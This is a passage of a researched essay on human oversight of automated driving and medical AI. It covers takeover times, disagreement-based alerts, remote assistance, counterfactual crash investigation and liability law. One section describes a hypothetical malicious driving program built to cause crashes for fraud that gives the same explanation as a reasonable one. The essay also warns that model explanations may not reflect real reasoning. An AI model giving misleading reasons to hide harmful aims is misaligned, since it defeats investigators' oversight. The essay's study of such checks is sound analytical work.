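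Averages are a poor basis for timing a warning because a minority of drivers need much longer than the rest to take control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to do so when there was no urgency.

Experiments on Level 3 driving often give drivers seven or eight seconds to take over. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, the request came when a car doing 100 kilometres an hour was seven seconds from a collision. *Highly automated driving* (2025) gave drivers eight seconds. Real cars can give much less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations that their steering software could not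 handle. On average, one requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

| | Time | Distance at 30 metres a second | Words spoken in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before the two test cars left their lane | about 0.5 s | 15 m | 1 |
| Average takeover time | 2.7 s | 82 m | 7 |
| Warning in the Delft simulator | 7 s | 210 m | 17 |
| One 25-word message | 10 s | 300 m | 25 |
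| Two opposing messages | 20 s | 600 m | 50 |

A driver can listen while reaching for the wheel, so the takeover time and the speaking time overlap. But in the Delft simulator, a driver who waited to hear the whole 25-word message would have crashed three seconds before it ended.

Starting the message earlier would help only if the software could recognise the problem from more than 300 metres away. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers have some time to spare but worse when they have far too much, partly because an early request can look like a false alarm. At this speed, an argument can usefully add at most a word or two about where to look, such as "truck ahead".

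Many drivers take over without waiting for a request. Wang and Zhou collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 systems by 364 drivers on real roads. About two-thirds involved the car's factory-fitted system, and the rest involved an add-on called openpilot. They studied 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept following the lane or another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the software disengaged in 65.6% of cases.

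Wang and Zhou also measured the *time to collision*, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the gap was still closing when the software disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the software disengaged. If a car is 30 metres behind a truck and closing at 10 metres a second, the time to collision is three seconds. After 1.2 seconds at the same closing speed, the gap is 18 metres and the time to collision is 1.8 seconds.

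These figures suggest that the danger often peaks just after the driver takes control, when a spoken argument would draw attention away from the road. They don't show that the drivers made things worse, because a gap that is already closing keeps shrinking until someone brakes hard enough, and the recordings don't show what the software would have done if the driver had left it on.

### Calling a person when two machines disagree

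Software could gain some time by detecting trouble before the driver does. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the period before the takeover. A takeover was more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead more aggressively than the model predicted a person would. The difference between the car's driving and the model's prediction can therefore serve as a warning.

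*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes a general method for using disagreement between two AI systems to decide when to call a person. A primary system makes a decision, and a secondary system, trained separately for the same task, makes its own. A third program, the arbitrator, measures the difference between the two decisions and calls a person if it exceeds a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but calls the person more often.

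Fridman and colleagues first tried the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The primary network's first choice of label was wrong for 25.2% of the images (its *top-1 error*), and the secondary network's was wrong for 29.0%. The two networks chose different labels for 23.3% of the images. Assuming that a person would label every image they received correctly, sending them these images cut the error to 10.7%. Sending the same number of images chosen at random would have cut it only to 25.2 × (1 − 0.233) = 19.3%.

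Disagreement between the two networks was a useful signal, since the primary network was wrong on 62.4% of the disputed images. But the networks agreed on 76.7% of the images, and no person would have seen the errors they shared, which made up 10.7% of all images and 14% of those they agreed on.

The assumption of a perfect person matters less than it might seem. If the person labels a share *h* of the disputed images correctly, the error as a percentage is

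10.7 + 23.3(1 − *h*)

At *h* = 0.8 this is 15.4%, still better than random selection with a perfect person. The person improves on the primary network whenever *h* is above 37.6%, the network's accuracy on the disputed images. Someone looking at a photograph without a deadline should easily exceed that, but a driver with three seconds to choose between two steering angles might not.

Fridman and colleagues paired the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot with their own neural network, which read video from a forward-facing camera. Each system produced a steering angle, and an arbitrator alerted the driver if the two angles differed by an average of more than about 3.3 degrees over one second of video (30 frames).

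Fridman and colleagues report in their abstract that the method predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. In their description of the test, however, 90.4% is the method's accuracy at telling one-second stretches of driving near a disengagement from other stretches, in a sample with equal numbers of each.

Moments near a disengagement make up much less than half of real driving. The data contained 6,500 disengagements and 420 hours of driving, and "near" meant from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after. If all the disengagements fell within those hours, only about 2.6% of the driving was near one. With an error rate of 9.6% in each direction, about four in five seconds of warning would then be false alarms. A driver would see a warning for nearly six seconds of every uneventful minute, and would probably soon ignore it.

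Some of the correct predictions may also have been of little use. Fridman and colleagues treated every disengagement as a situation a person handled better than Autopilot. But Wang and Zhou discarded more than 60% of their takeovers because the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, or because the context was unclear.

The two steering systems were also less independent than the method requires. The secondary network was trained on recordings of Autopilot keeping its lane, so it may have learned some of Autopilot's mistakes. If both systems follow the same misleading line on the road, the arbitrator detects no disagreement to report.

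Fridman and colleagues installed the system in a Tesla, where a large screen showed both steering commands and the words "disagreement detected" within 200 milliseconds, the time a car at 30 metres a second takes to travel six metres. The system appeared to work in a rush-hour demonstration, but the team did not measure whether drivers responded better. The machines argue only in the sense that they produce different answers. Neither gives a reason, so the driver must look at the road to find out which one is right, or whether both are wrong. This brevity helps in an emergency, because a driver can read a short warning much faster than follow an argument.

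### Advising a car that has stopped

A remote agent has more time when the car is stationary. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, an agent's answer arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", most of which the agent presumably spends looking and thinking. Half of all signals take less than about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres, and less than about 250 milliseconds for its centres in the Philippines. Markey's office considers such delays a safety risk and points out that no federal standard limits them. The concern makes sense for remote driving, since a car on a motorway covers 7.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but it is much weaker when the car is standing still and waiting for advice.

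Remote staff cannot act quickly enough to prevent a sudden collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo taxi braked from 17 miles an hour but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Motional's arrangement comes closest to having a model propose and a person decide. When Motional's car meets an ambiguous situation, such as unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends a remote operator a description and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another path. The software then checks the road again and keeps the car stopped if it detects a risk.

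A manoeuvre that needs approval therefore has to pass two checks, one by the operator and one by the software. Suppose the operator wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 20 and the software fails to block one in 20. If their errors are independent, only one dangerous plan in 400 goes ahead. But the operator sees the street through the car's own cameras, so glare or a blocked view could mislead both, much as the two image networks converged on the same wrong labels.

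Zoox shows its operators what the software detects and intends to do, which is a kind of wordless explanation. Tesla's operators come closest to making the final decision, since they can drive the car themselves as a last resort, starting from a standstill. Even at their limit of 10 miles an hour, the car travels 45 metres during a 10-second message.

All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. This doesn't establish that the cars need little help, because if each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 1.4 million a week, or more than three for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips.

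Time pressure probably did not cause the mistake with the school bus in Austin. The bus's stop arms were still out when the taxi drove off, so even a slightly old image would probably have shown them to the agent.

A short argument might have prevented the agent's wrong answer. If the software had sent "Red lights flashing, stop arm out. Plan is to wait" instead of a bare question, the agent would have had to contradict specific evidence to give that answer. This would work only if the software had detected the lights and the arm, which the NTSB's account does not establish. Such messages could also encourage automation bias, where agents approve whatever plan appears on the screen. Waymo measures its agents' handling time as well as their correctness, which gives agents a reason not to read long messages.

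### Questioning a car after a crash

An investigator has time to hear any number of arguments before reaching a conclusion about a crash, but the car's stated reasons may reveal very little.

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated crash. A driverless car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way but is signalling a right turn. The driverless car goes ahead, the other car continues straight on, and they collide. The driverless car's program might be reasonable and have relied on the signal, as many people would. It might be impatient and have given no weight to the risk. Or it might be malicious, designed to cause crashes for insurance fraud. Judson and colleagues point out that the reasonable program and the malicious one could give the same explanation, that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring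 the car closer to its goal.

"What if" questions can tell them apart:

| Program | Might it have stayed still if the other car's signal had been different? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Malicious | No | Yes |

The malicious program waits because it wants the other car to pull out in front of it.

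Judson and colleagues built a tool that answers such questions by proof. The investigator begins with the car's log, which records the situation as the software perceived it, and turns it into a list of conditions. One might be

position = 1.376 and signal = right

To ask a "what if" question, the investigator changes a condition or replaces it with a range, such as

1.0 ≤ position ≤ 1.5

and excludes the original situation. The tool then runs the car's program with symbols in place of numbers and collects the conditions under which each path through the code leads to each action. This is called *symbolic execution*. Finally, a theorem-proving program checks whether the car *might* have stopped, meaning in at least one of the situations covered, or *would* have stopped, meaning in all of them. If the answer to "would it?" is no, the tool produces a situation in which it doesn't.

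A proof covers the whole range of positions, whereas ordinary testing can try a thousand and miss the one that matters. Judson and colleagues say that the car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie, but this holds only if the company hands over the real program and an accurate log. If the camera software wrongly detected that the other car was signalling, the questions would show a reasonable decision based on what the software reported, and the investigator would need video to find the error. The method also covers only what the car would decide, not how other drivers would react. It needs a lot of computing, and the demonstration used a simulated car whose program was presumably much simpler than a commercial driving system.

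An investigator could test an explanation that a car gives in words by changing the recorded scene and running the program again. If the software reports that it slowed for a cyclist, the investigator can remove the cyclist. If the car still slows, the cyclist was probably not the reason. Passengers can't do this, and they may well believe a fluent explanation, as people in Palod and colleagues' experiment often did.

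"What if" questions could also establish who made the decision in Austin. An investigator would keep the bus, its lights and the traffic the same and change only the agent's reply. If the taxi would have waited after "Yes" but drove off after "No", the agent made the decision, regardless of how Waymo describes the agent's role. If it would have driven off either way, the software made the decision. The investigator could also ask whether any view of the stop arm would have made the software reject a "No".

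Debate seems more useful here than elsewhere in driving. One model could argue that the program was reasonable and another that it was reckless, each choosing the "what if" questions that best support its side. The theorem prover would answer those questions, so neither model could invent the answers, just as the debating programs in the handwritten-digit experiment could not fake a pixel.

### The case for leaving people out

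Drivers may take over too late and remote staff can only react after an emergency, which is one reason to build cars that need neither. Waymo's letter provides the best evidence for this approach. Over their first 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if a remote specialist never answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. People also introduce errors, as the agent in Austin did.

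One reply is that Waymo's record comes from cars with remote assistance, so it does not show how they would do without it. Another is that software faults repeat across a fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025. Yet most of the violations came after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and in November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether the update was adequate. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles.

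A separate recall in 2026 concerned software that might drive a car at speed into a closed freeway construction zone. According to NHTSA's notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. People had more than three seconds to make that decision.

Stopping is not always safe either. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car manually. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to disengage the software and drive the car into a garage. An ambulance stuck behind the car would have been delayed that whole time.

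These replies support keeping people who can restrict where a fleet drives, help a car that has stopped, and move one that is in the way, but none of them defends relying on the driver to take over in an emergency. The crash figures and the school bus violations are compatible, since a fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still repeatedly break one important rule.

### Evidence for each role

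For drivers, researchers should compare handing over control with letting the car keep it. In a simulator, the car could respond to the same hazards with a warning tone, a tone and two words about where to look, a full spoken reason, or an emergency stop. Collisions among the slowest tenth of drivers would matter more than the average takeover time. If the emergency stop led to fewer collisions than the best warning, using the driver as a fallback would not be justified, at least for those hazards. If the two words reduced collisions and the full reason did not, manufacturers would have grounds to use the shorter warning.

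Remote assistance would be easier to test, because companies already record it. Waymo trains its agents on playbacks of real events, and it could add similar scenes with known answers to their normal work when no car is waiting. Some agents would see only a question, others would see a proposed plan with the evidence for it, and others would see the plan, the evidence and an objection. Each version would need about 2,300 test requests to detect a fall in wrong answers from 2% to 1%. That is about 33 for each of the 70 agents on duty at one time, and differences between agents would raise the number somewhat.

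The companies could also replay in simulation the most dangerous requests their software has sent to remote agents, and give it a wrong answer or none. If the software nearly always rejected wrong answers and waited safely when it got none, the companies' claim that agents only advise would be well supported, and the case for doing without agents would be stronger. If it often followed wrong answers, the agents would be making safety decisions, and the companies should train and staff for that. Regulators would need the results and the number of requests per thousand miles, a figure every company has so far withheld.

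Researchers could give investigators a blind test. They would write reasonable, impatient and malicious driving programs, stage a crash with each, and ask investigators to identify which program was driving. Some investigators would get only the program's stated reasons, some the video and logs, some the "what if" tool, and some the tool with two opposing advocates suggesting questions. Judson and colleagues' example implies that investigators with only the stated reasons couldn't tell the reasonable program from the malicious one. If the test confirmed this, investigators should give little weight to a car's own account of a crash until someone has checked it against the program.

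## Whether the person who decides can fairly be held accountable

Even if "what if" questions showed that the remote agent's "No" caused the Austin taxi to pass the school bus, investigators would not yet know whether the agent deserved blame. They also would not know who should have paid if the taxi had hit a child, or who should have explained the decision to the parents.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing between kinds of responsibility. People have *causal responsibility* for an outcome if something they did or failed to do contributed to it. *Moral responsibility* concerns whether they deserve blame or praise. *Legal liability* means that they may have to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it.

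The political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted in *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021), defines accountability as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". In his fuller definition, a person explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court, which can question them and pass judgement, and they may then face consequences. Staffan Lindberg, another political scientist, distinguishes punishing people for refusing to explain from punishing them for what they did.

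Suppose the software finds no fracture in a patient's sore wrist, a nurse practitioner agrees after a quick look, and the patient goes home with a broken bone. The software's error and the nurse's agreement both caused the harm. The nurse deserves less blame if the clinic allowed only two minutes per patient. Even if the clinic's insurer pays all the compensation, the nurse may still owe the patient an honest account of what happened.

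### Someone who can be questioned

People who want a human to make the final decision argue that a harmed patient should be able to demand reasons from someone who will face consequences if those reasons are bad. A model can write reasons but has nothing at stake, so they conclude that a person must decide.

The best objection to requiring a human decision-maker for the sake of accountability is that a company can answer for a model, as it does for a faulty drug or a driverless taxi. The need for somebody to be answerable therefore doesn't show that a person must decide each case. Supporters of the requirement would also need to show that only someone who has considered the particular patient can justify what happened to them. That claim is convincing for a choice between two cancer operations, but much less so for deciding whether a line on an X-ray is a break.

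*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024) gives a fuller account of the doctor's role. It draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people reason properly only when they offer claims that others can challenge, as "fellow workers" would. The paper extends this to patients. A patient who knows no medicine can still make the doctor look for an independent reason by asking why the doctor accepts the software's answer. Patients also have knowledge of their own. For example, a patient may know they are in pain when software that predicts opioid misuse leads the doctor to disbelieve them.

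The paper also objects to the usual advice that doctors should weigh ethical principles, such as accuracy and informed consent, against each other. O'Neill argues that no scale exists for weighing them. On this account, practical judgement means finding an action that satisfies several principles at once, much like solving a set of equations. If the patient with the sore wrist is a violinist who dreads a cast, the doctor might propose a removable splint and a second X-ray in ten days. This protects the bone, and the patient can understand and agree to it.

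The idea that patients' questions would reduce automation bias is plausible but untested. The paper reports that earlier attempts to reduce the bias by making users more accountable had little success. It predicts that a conversation with a patient would work better, partly because people reason more carefully when they know they must give reasons but don't know which kind. However, a doctor could just repeat the model's argument to the patient, which becomes easier as the model gets better at arguing.

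According to the paper, the proposal asks patients to give reasons for their decisions but does not make them liable for the outcomes. This distinction is its answer to the possible objection that the proposal puts a burden on sick people.

Giving a human the final decision can weaken a patient's right to an explanation. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people safeguards against decisions "based solely on automated processing". Because a clinician usually makes the formal decision, most medical AI falls outside the article. The patient then has a weaker claim to know how the software reached its answer, even if the clinician accepted that answer without questioning it.

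### Blame without control

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that control over a complex system is spread among many people and machines, but people tend to blame the nearest human after an accident, so that person may take far more blame than their control over the system justifies. Ryan and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink".

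*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys diagnostic software that outperforms its doctors and asks them only to check the output. Because checking is quicker than diagnosing, the clinic also gives them more patients. The doctors soon approve nearly everything. When the software makes a mistake, the decision is formally the doctor's, although the clinic designed the work so that real checking was almost impossible.

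Giorgetti and colleagues recommend that clinics give doctors more time and training, but the extra time reduces the money the software saves. If a diagnosis takes five minutes without the software and properly checking the software's answer takes four, the clinic saves only one minute per patient. A manager who needs to justify the software's price will be tempted to allow only two minutes for the check.

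Another reply is that some of the people who take the blame deserve it, such as a doctor who has ample time and never looks at the X-ray. Elish's argument is compatible with this, so the dispute is about how much of the blame the doctor should bear.

Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He argues that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty software look acceptable. If both are true, an oversight rule can leave the public worse off than no rule, because without one the agency might have had to fix the software or abandon it. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit this evidence to public review.

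A defender of oversight can reply that medicine has other safeguards, since regulators review many devices before sale. They can also say that a doctor who catches some errors is better than no doctor at all, but this holds only if the doctor doesn't also reject too much good advice. Green's demand for evidence seems right, because a hospital that counts on its doctors as a safeguard should know their recovery rate. The dermatology physicians who used CORA recovered from only about a third of its wrong answers.

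Ryan and colleagues want to trace responsibility so that organisations can learn from accidents and stop putting employees in positions where they are likely to be blamed unfairly. They reject the view of some philosophers who welcome the prospect that nobody can be blamed, because then nobody is blamed unfairly.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

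The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict her path. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it identified an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds were left. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response to limit false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

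Several of Uber's decisions made the operator's attention more important. The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Some months earlier, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had a camera trained on the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

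Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

Elish's description only partly fits this outcome. Vasquez had a clear task and probably had time to do it, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had given one person the monotonous job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and had removed many of the safeguards that might have saved Herzberg if that person stopped paying attention. The investigators assigned responsibility widely, but only the operator faced a criminal charge.

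Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching or if the software had tracked Herzberg properly. A second employee or working emergency brakes might also have saved her. Each failure mattered because the others also occurred, so their causal shares don't have to add up to 100%, and it would be a mistake to ask what percentage of the death Vasquez caused. A better test of blame is whether an ordinary operator in the same job would have done much better. If most operators would eventually have stopped watching, more of the blame belongs to the company that designed the job.

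Ryan and colleagues use the crash to demonstrate a method for mapping who has which safety task. They look for problems such as tasks that nobody has, tasks that two people each leave to the other, and duties that nobody communicates. A company can do this before an accident. At Uber, doing so might have prompted someone to ask who was checking that operators watched the road.

### How much the person contributes

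Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to calculate causal responsibility as an average over many decisions. Let *X* be the person's action and *Y* the software's advice. Their measure is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an action *X*, it is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible actions, where *p* is the probability of each one. *H*(*X*) is an observer's uncertainty about the person's action before seeing the advice, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The ratio *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) is 0 if the advice determines the action and 1 if it makes no difference.

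Suppose the software reports a fracture in half of all patients, and a doctor follows it in 90% of cases, whichever answer it gives. The doctor then also treats half of the patients for a fracture, so *H*(*X*) is 1. Once the observer knows the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

The doctor's responsibility is therefore 47%. At other rates it would be:

| Share of advice followed | Responsibility |
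|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

The measure captures influence and nothing else. A doctor who overrules the software at random gets the same score as one who overrules it only when it is wrong, if both do so equally often. A doctor who examines every wrist carefully and agrees with an accurate model 99% of the time scores 8%, as does one who approves 99% of its answers without looking. (A doctor who always did the opposite of what the software advised would score 0%.)

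Douer and Meyer compared the measure with the behaviour of 60 students, who sorted simulated factory items into intact and defective ones. Their only clues were the length of a rectangle on a screen and a red or green signal from the software. For half the students, the lengths were hard to tell apart. Each student used two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87% of the time. The researchers calculated how much responsibility an ideal user would have, measured how much each student had, and asked the students how much they felt they had contributed.

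| Task and software | Ideal user | Measured | Felt, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, 69% software | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, 87% software | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, 69% software | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, 87% software | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The biggest gap was among students who did the hard task with the better software. An ideal user would have left nearly everything to the software, but these students overestimated their own ability and intervened much more. They would have done better by always following the software's signal. Taking more responsibility in this sense made their work worse, so a court should not treat a high score as evidence of care.

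How responsible the students felt matched their measured responsibility quite closely once the researchers put both on the same scale. The ratings depended most on how good the students thought the software was. They rated another user's remaining responsibility for the work at 5.9 out of 7 with the weaker software and between 4.3 and 5.0 with the stronger. This slightly supports the idea that outsiders will excuse a doctor who relied on a very good model, though jurors looking at an injured patient may judge differently from students thinking about factory parts.

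Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person in charge of a far superior machine doesn't ensure that the person contributes meaningfully. This supports Elish's worry that people will be blamed for what they don't control. But a low score doesn't always excuse the person. Vasquez's score would probably have been low on that drive because the software did nearly all the driving, but Vasquez's job was to step in at the few moments when it failed.

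### When the doctor and the model disagree

The person who makes the final decision is most clearly responsible when they reject the model's advice. In *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) sort conflicts between doctor and software by cause, using three breast cancer patients as examples. The first conflict comes from a mistake by the doctor, who copied earlier treatments incorrectly from the file. The second comes from a malfunction, in which the software misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone with no symptoms. Only the third is a true disagreement, in which the doctor sees no cancer, the software reports an early one, and the doctor can understand how it got that result.

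Sorting conflicts this way is easy afterwards, but a doctor in the middle of one may not know which kind it is. Kempt and colleagues worry that doctors will feel they have to justify every departure from the software, while the software cannot take responsibility for its errors. Doctors might then become reluctant to make independent diagnoses.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes three policies that other researchers have proposed for when a doctor and a model disagree. The doctor could defer to the model, on the grounds that it learned from the judgements of many experts. The doctor could overrule it, at least when its output can't be verified. Or the doctor could follow Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" and ask another doctor.

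To see the downsides of the policies, suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of wrists correctly and a model 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 patients, they agree on the right answer in 72 cases, agree on the wrong one in 2, and disagree in 26. The model is right in 18 of the disagreements and the doctor in 8.

| Policy | Right answers in 100 | Second opinions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule the model | 80 | 0 |
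| Defer to the model | 90 | 0 |
| Ask a second doctor who is right 80% of the time | about 93 | 26 |
| Ask a second doctor who is right 60% of the time | about 88 | 26 |

Sending disputed cases to a second doctor beats deferring only if that doctor is right in more than 18 of the 26 cases (69%). That is far from certain, because disputed cases tend to be difficult for any doctor. This approach also requires a second doctor to be available for a quarter of the patients, and it does not help the two patients whose doctor and model agree on the wrong answer.

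The rule helps with accountability because two people who can be questioned have considered the case, and the doctor who overrules the model doesn't have to defend the decision alone. As with a model's second opinion, though, the second doctor should not see the first diagnosis beforehand.

Pozzi and colleagues reject all three policies as general rules, although they accept that each can sometimes be right. They describe a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An imaginary treatment model recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. An untreated clot in the lung can kill, but very small ones may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice open. The patient has also had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about bleeding.

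The model compares this patient with similar stable patients who did well on the drugs. The doctor knows about the patient's worries and past experience, which may not fit any category in the model's data. Simply deferring to the model or overruling it would discard one of these sources of information. A second doctor might agree with either side without showing that the other had been unreasonable. Pozzi and colleagues argue that the doctor should first work out what kind of disagreement it is, and that both the doctor and the model may be wrong or partly right. They also argue that a disagreement can be useful because it draws attention to real uncertainty.

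Their criticism is persuasive for treatments that depend on the patient's values. It is less helpful to a nurse practitioner with a full waiting room who must decide how to treat the next patient's wrist. A hospital could reasonably use Kempt and Nagel's rule for factual questions, such as whether a bone is broken, and expect clinicians to talk with the patient when the dispute is about treatment.

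A model that argues might also help to identify the kind of disagreement. Kempt and colleagues thought doctors and diagnostic software could not settle a dispute by exchanging reasons. Language models can now take part in such an exchange, and a doctor might learn from it that the model had no information about the patient's earlier bleeding. But the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, so the doctor should use it only to check facts about the patient.

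### The law for medical software

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Giorgetti and colleagues observe that the article gives little detail on how to achieve this oversight in practice. Article 14 is a safety rule and doesn't set out who compensates a patient, although a court may hold doctors to the supervisory role it gives them.

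Most European clinics don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028. The law that postponed these dates came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The oversight rules for medical devices could still change because, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can limit the Act's application where a sector's own laws contain similar AI requirements.

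Ankolekar also finds that the Act gives patients a legal basis to ask for an explanation. Article 86 limits that right to uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, so a patient whose X-ray was analysed by an ordinary fracture detector may be unable to rely on it.

In the United States, federal law exempts some advisory software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets this test. It says developers should describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information. The aim is for clinicians to rely mainly on their own judgement.

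Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the FDA's test because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendation. The FDA therefore does not assume that a clinician who is allowed to overrule software is able to do so. The sepsis system with two advocates would probably fail for this reason, however well the advocates argued.

The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a fracture detector counts as a device even if it explains its findings perfectly. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device too. This could complicate the plan to make patients fellow workers, because a developer who wanted patients to question the model directly might have to meet the stricter rules.

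A developer's satisfying the FDA's test doesn't determine who is liable for a mistake. A doctor who used the system could still lose a malpractice case, which in most countries depends on whether the doctor met the accepted standard of care.

### The law for cars that drive themselves

Great Britain has some of the clearest rules on compensation. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer compensates the victims and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to prove which line of code or engineer caused the crash.

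The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but the protection ends if that person doesn't take over within the allowed time after a valid request. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The Act's fairness will depend heavily on how much time drivers get, since some take many times longer than average to resume control.

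American rules differ by state. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator for purposes of traffic law. Under that rule, a ticket for passing the school bus in Austin would go to Waymo, not to the agent in Michigan.

After a crash in a Level 2 car, a court can divide the damages between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. It assigned the other third to Tesla, which said it would appeal. Guilt in a criminal case is harder to divide than compensation.

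Regulators treat time pressure differently in medicine and driving. When a clinician lacks time, the FDA concludes that the clinician can't be the main safeguard, so it keeps regulating the software. The rules for Level 3 cars give the driver a few seconds to take over and then, in Britain at least, make the driver responsible again. This difference is hard to justify unless the car can stop safely when nobody takes over.

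### Whether a record of the debate protects the doctor

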